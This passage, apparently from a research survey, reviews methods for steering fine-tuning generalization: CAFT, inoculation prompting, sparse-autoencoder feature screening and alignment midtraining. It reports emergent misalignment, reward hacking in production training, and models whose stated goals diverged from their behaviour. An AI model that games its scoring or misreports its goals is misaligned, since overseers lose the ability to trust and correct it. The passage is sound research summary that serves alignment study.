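| Best weights, chosen with the test answers | 93.1 | 97.2 |

Ten labels improved the original models by only 1.3 and 1.0 points, and a single label made the smaller model worse. The last row suggests that some combinations of the heads were much better than those found with ten labels, although choosing the weights using the test answers exaggerates the difference.

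A separate test used two sets of preferences that often conflict, one for helpful answers and one for harmless ones. Reweighting with examples of harmlessness raised accuracy on harmlessness from 52.2% to 57.7% but lowered accuracy on helpfulness from 68.0% to 64.2%. Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new examples, raised accuracy on harmlessness to 73.3% but lowered accuracy on helpfulness to 32.1%.

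HyRe did no better than weighting the heads equally in four tests where the data themselves changed, such as one using satellite photographs from new places and times. The researchers think the heads may not have covered the behaviour these tests required. The method therefore seems better suited to disagreements between people than to features that separate in a new setting, which is the problem ACE addresses.

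### Blocking an unwanted concept

Fine-tuning can teach a model more than developers intended. A model fine-tuned to give unsafe medical advice, for instance, may also behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. The training examples fit both "give unsafe medical advice" and "behave badly in general".

Casademunt and colleagues proposed *concept ablation fine-tuning*, or CAFT, in 2025. It assumes that a concept corresponds to one or more directions in the model's internal activity. If $v$ is such a direction, with length 1, and $h$ is the list of numbers that represents the model's activity at some point, CAFT replaces $h$ with

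$$h-(h\cdot v)\,v$$

throughout fine-tuning. This removes the part of $h$ that lies along $v$, so the model has to learn the task without it.

In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared CAFT with several other methods in nine set-ups, using models of up to 70 billion parameters. Each training set displayed a wanted trait and an unwanted one. In one set-up, the model was trained on dangerous advice about extreme sports, translated into French, and was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned. On average, other methods offered a better trade-off than CAFT between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one, but the confidence intervals were wide and the ranking varied between set-ups.

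One of those methods is *inoculation prompting*. Developers instruct the model to show the unwanted trait during training, then remove the instruction afterwards. Because the instruction already accounts for the trait, training puts less pressure on the model to acquire it permanently. One experiment in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) resembles the captioned faces. Llama 3 8B learned to rate the sentiment of reviews from data in which every review that mentioned food had a high score. However, prompts that resemble the removed instruction can bring the trait back. Riché and colleagues reduced this problem by replacing the instruction with a small removable set of weights, trained beforehand on examples of the unwanted trait.

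All these methods require developers to identify the unwanted concept first, so they do not generate candidates. They come from research on emergent misalignment and the internal workings of language models, not from Armstrong's proposal.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, added a way to find candidate features. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. A statistical test identifies the features that best distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones in a preference dataset, and a user decides which of these features the model should not learn. With this procedure, they found that training on Dolci, a widely used public dataset, made a model easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers.

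The researchers also tested whether they could block a concept once they had chosen it. They altered the data for 5% of the prompts to teach Llama-3.1-8B traits such as overconfidence and excessive formality. This was enough to produce every trait, and most of their interventions substantially reduced the traits. The researchers knew the traits in advance, so the experiment did not test whether they could discover them.

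The full procedure is closer to Armstrong's two stages than CAFT is, because it produces several interpretations and lets the user choose among them. However, it does not train a separate model for each interpretation, so the user can't compare such models' outputs on an unfamiliar input before choosing.

### Fine-tuning examples that fit two motives

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) is the largest direct test of this ambiguity. Its models assign crews to trading voyages in a fictional world. A model can follow a charter, which shares work fairly among qualified crews, or choose the cheapest crew. The researchers wrote 8,192 fine-tuning examples in which the crew chosen under the charter is also the cheapest.

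Before fine-tuning, they trained the models on documents that describe dispatchers with one of the two motives. This step, called *midtraining*, could influence which motive a model learns from the ambiguous examples. The table shows how often GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, followed the motive in its documents when the two motives conflicted.

| Motive in the documents | Only ambiguous examples | 2% of examples favour the other motive |
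|---|---|---|
| Follow the charter | 90% | 13% |
| Choose the cheapest crew | 92% | 46% |

The documents determined the outcome when every example was ambiguous, but 164 contrary examples were enough to reverse it. Baines and colleagues treat this sensitivity as a weakness of midtraining. It would be a weakness if the contrary examples were mistakes, but useful if developers had chosen them deliberately, since DivDis also relies on a few labels that distinguish the candidates.

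The models' answers to questions were a poor indicator of which motive determined their behavior. The model that had switched to choosing the cheapest crew still endorsed the charter about as often as the model that followed it. Developers who only asked the model about its goal would probably have missed the change.

The effect also depended on the training method. In a smaller model, charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after ordinary fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Most of the experiments used one random seed per condition, so the exact figures are uncertain. The researchers named both motives at the start. Their work comes from research on midtraining and does not refer to Armstrong.

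Two other studies suggest that developers cannot easily predict or control which generalization a model will learn. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that the same fine-tuning on insecure code made a model more misaligned when applied at some stages of its original training and slightly safer at others. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) examines how far behaviour learned in one subject spreads to another. For each pair of subjects, the relationship between what models learned in the first and how they behaved in the second was nearly the same across model families, sizes and common training settings. Adjusting those settings therefore generally could not limit the spread without also limiting the learning developers wanted. However, updating only three consecutive layers of the network could change how far the behaviour spread.

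### Use by frontier laboratories

No frontier laboratory appears to have reported using ACE or concept extrapolation under that name, but some have tested other ways to influence how models generalize. Riché and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in production reinforcement learning. The misalignment came from reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored.

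Results on midtraining are mixed. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported in May 2026 that training on documents about the company's principles for its models improved behaviour in situations that later training did not cover. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports that the effects of midtraining tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. In more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour, models trained on documents about aligned AI scored about the same as models trained on documents about misaligned AI.
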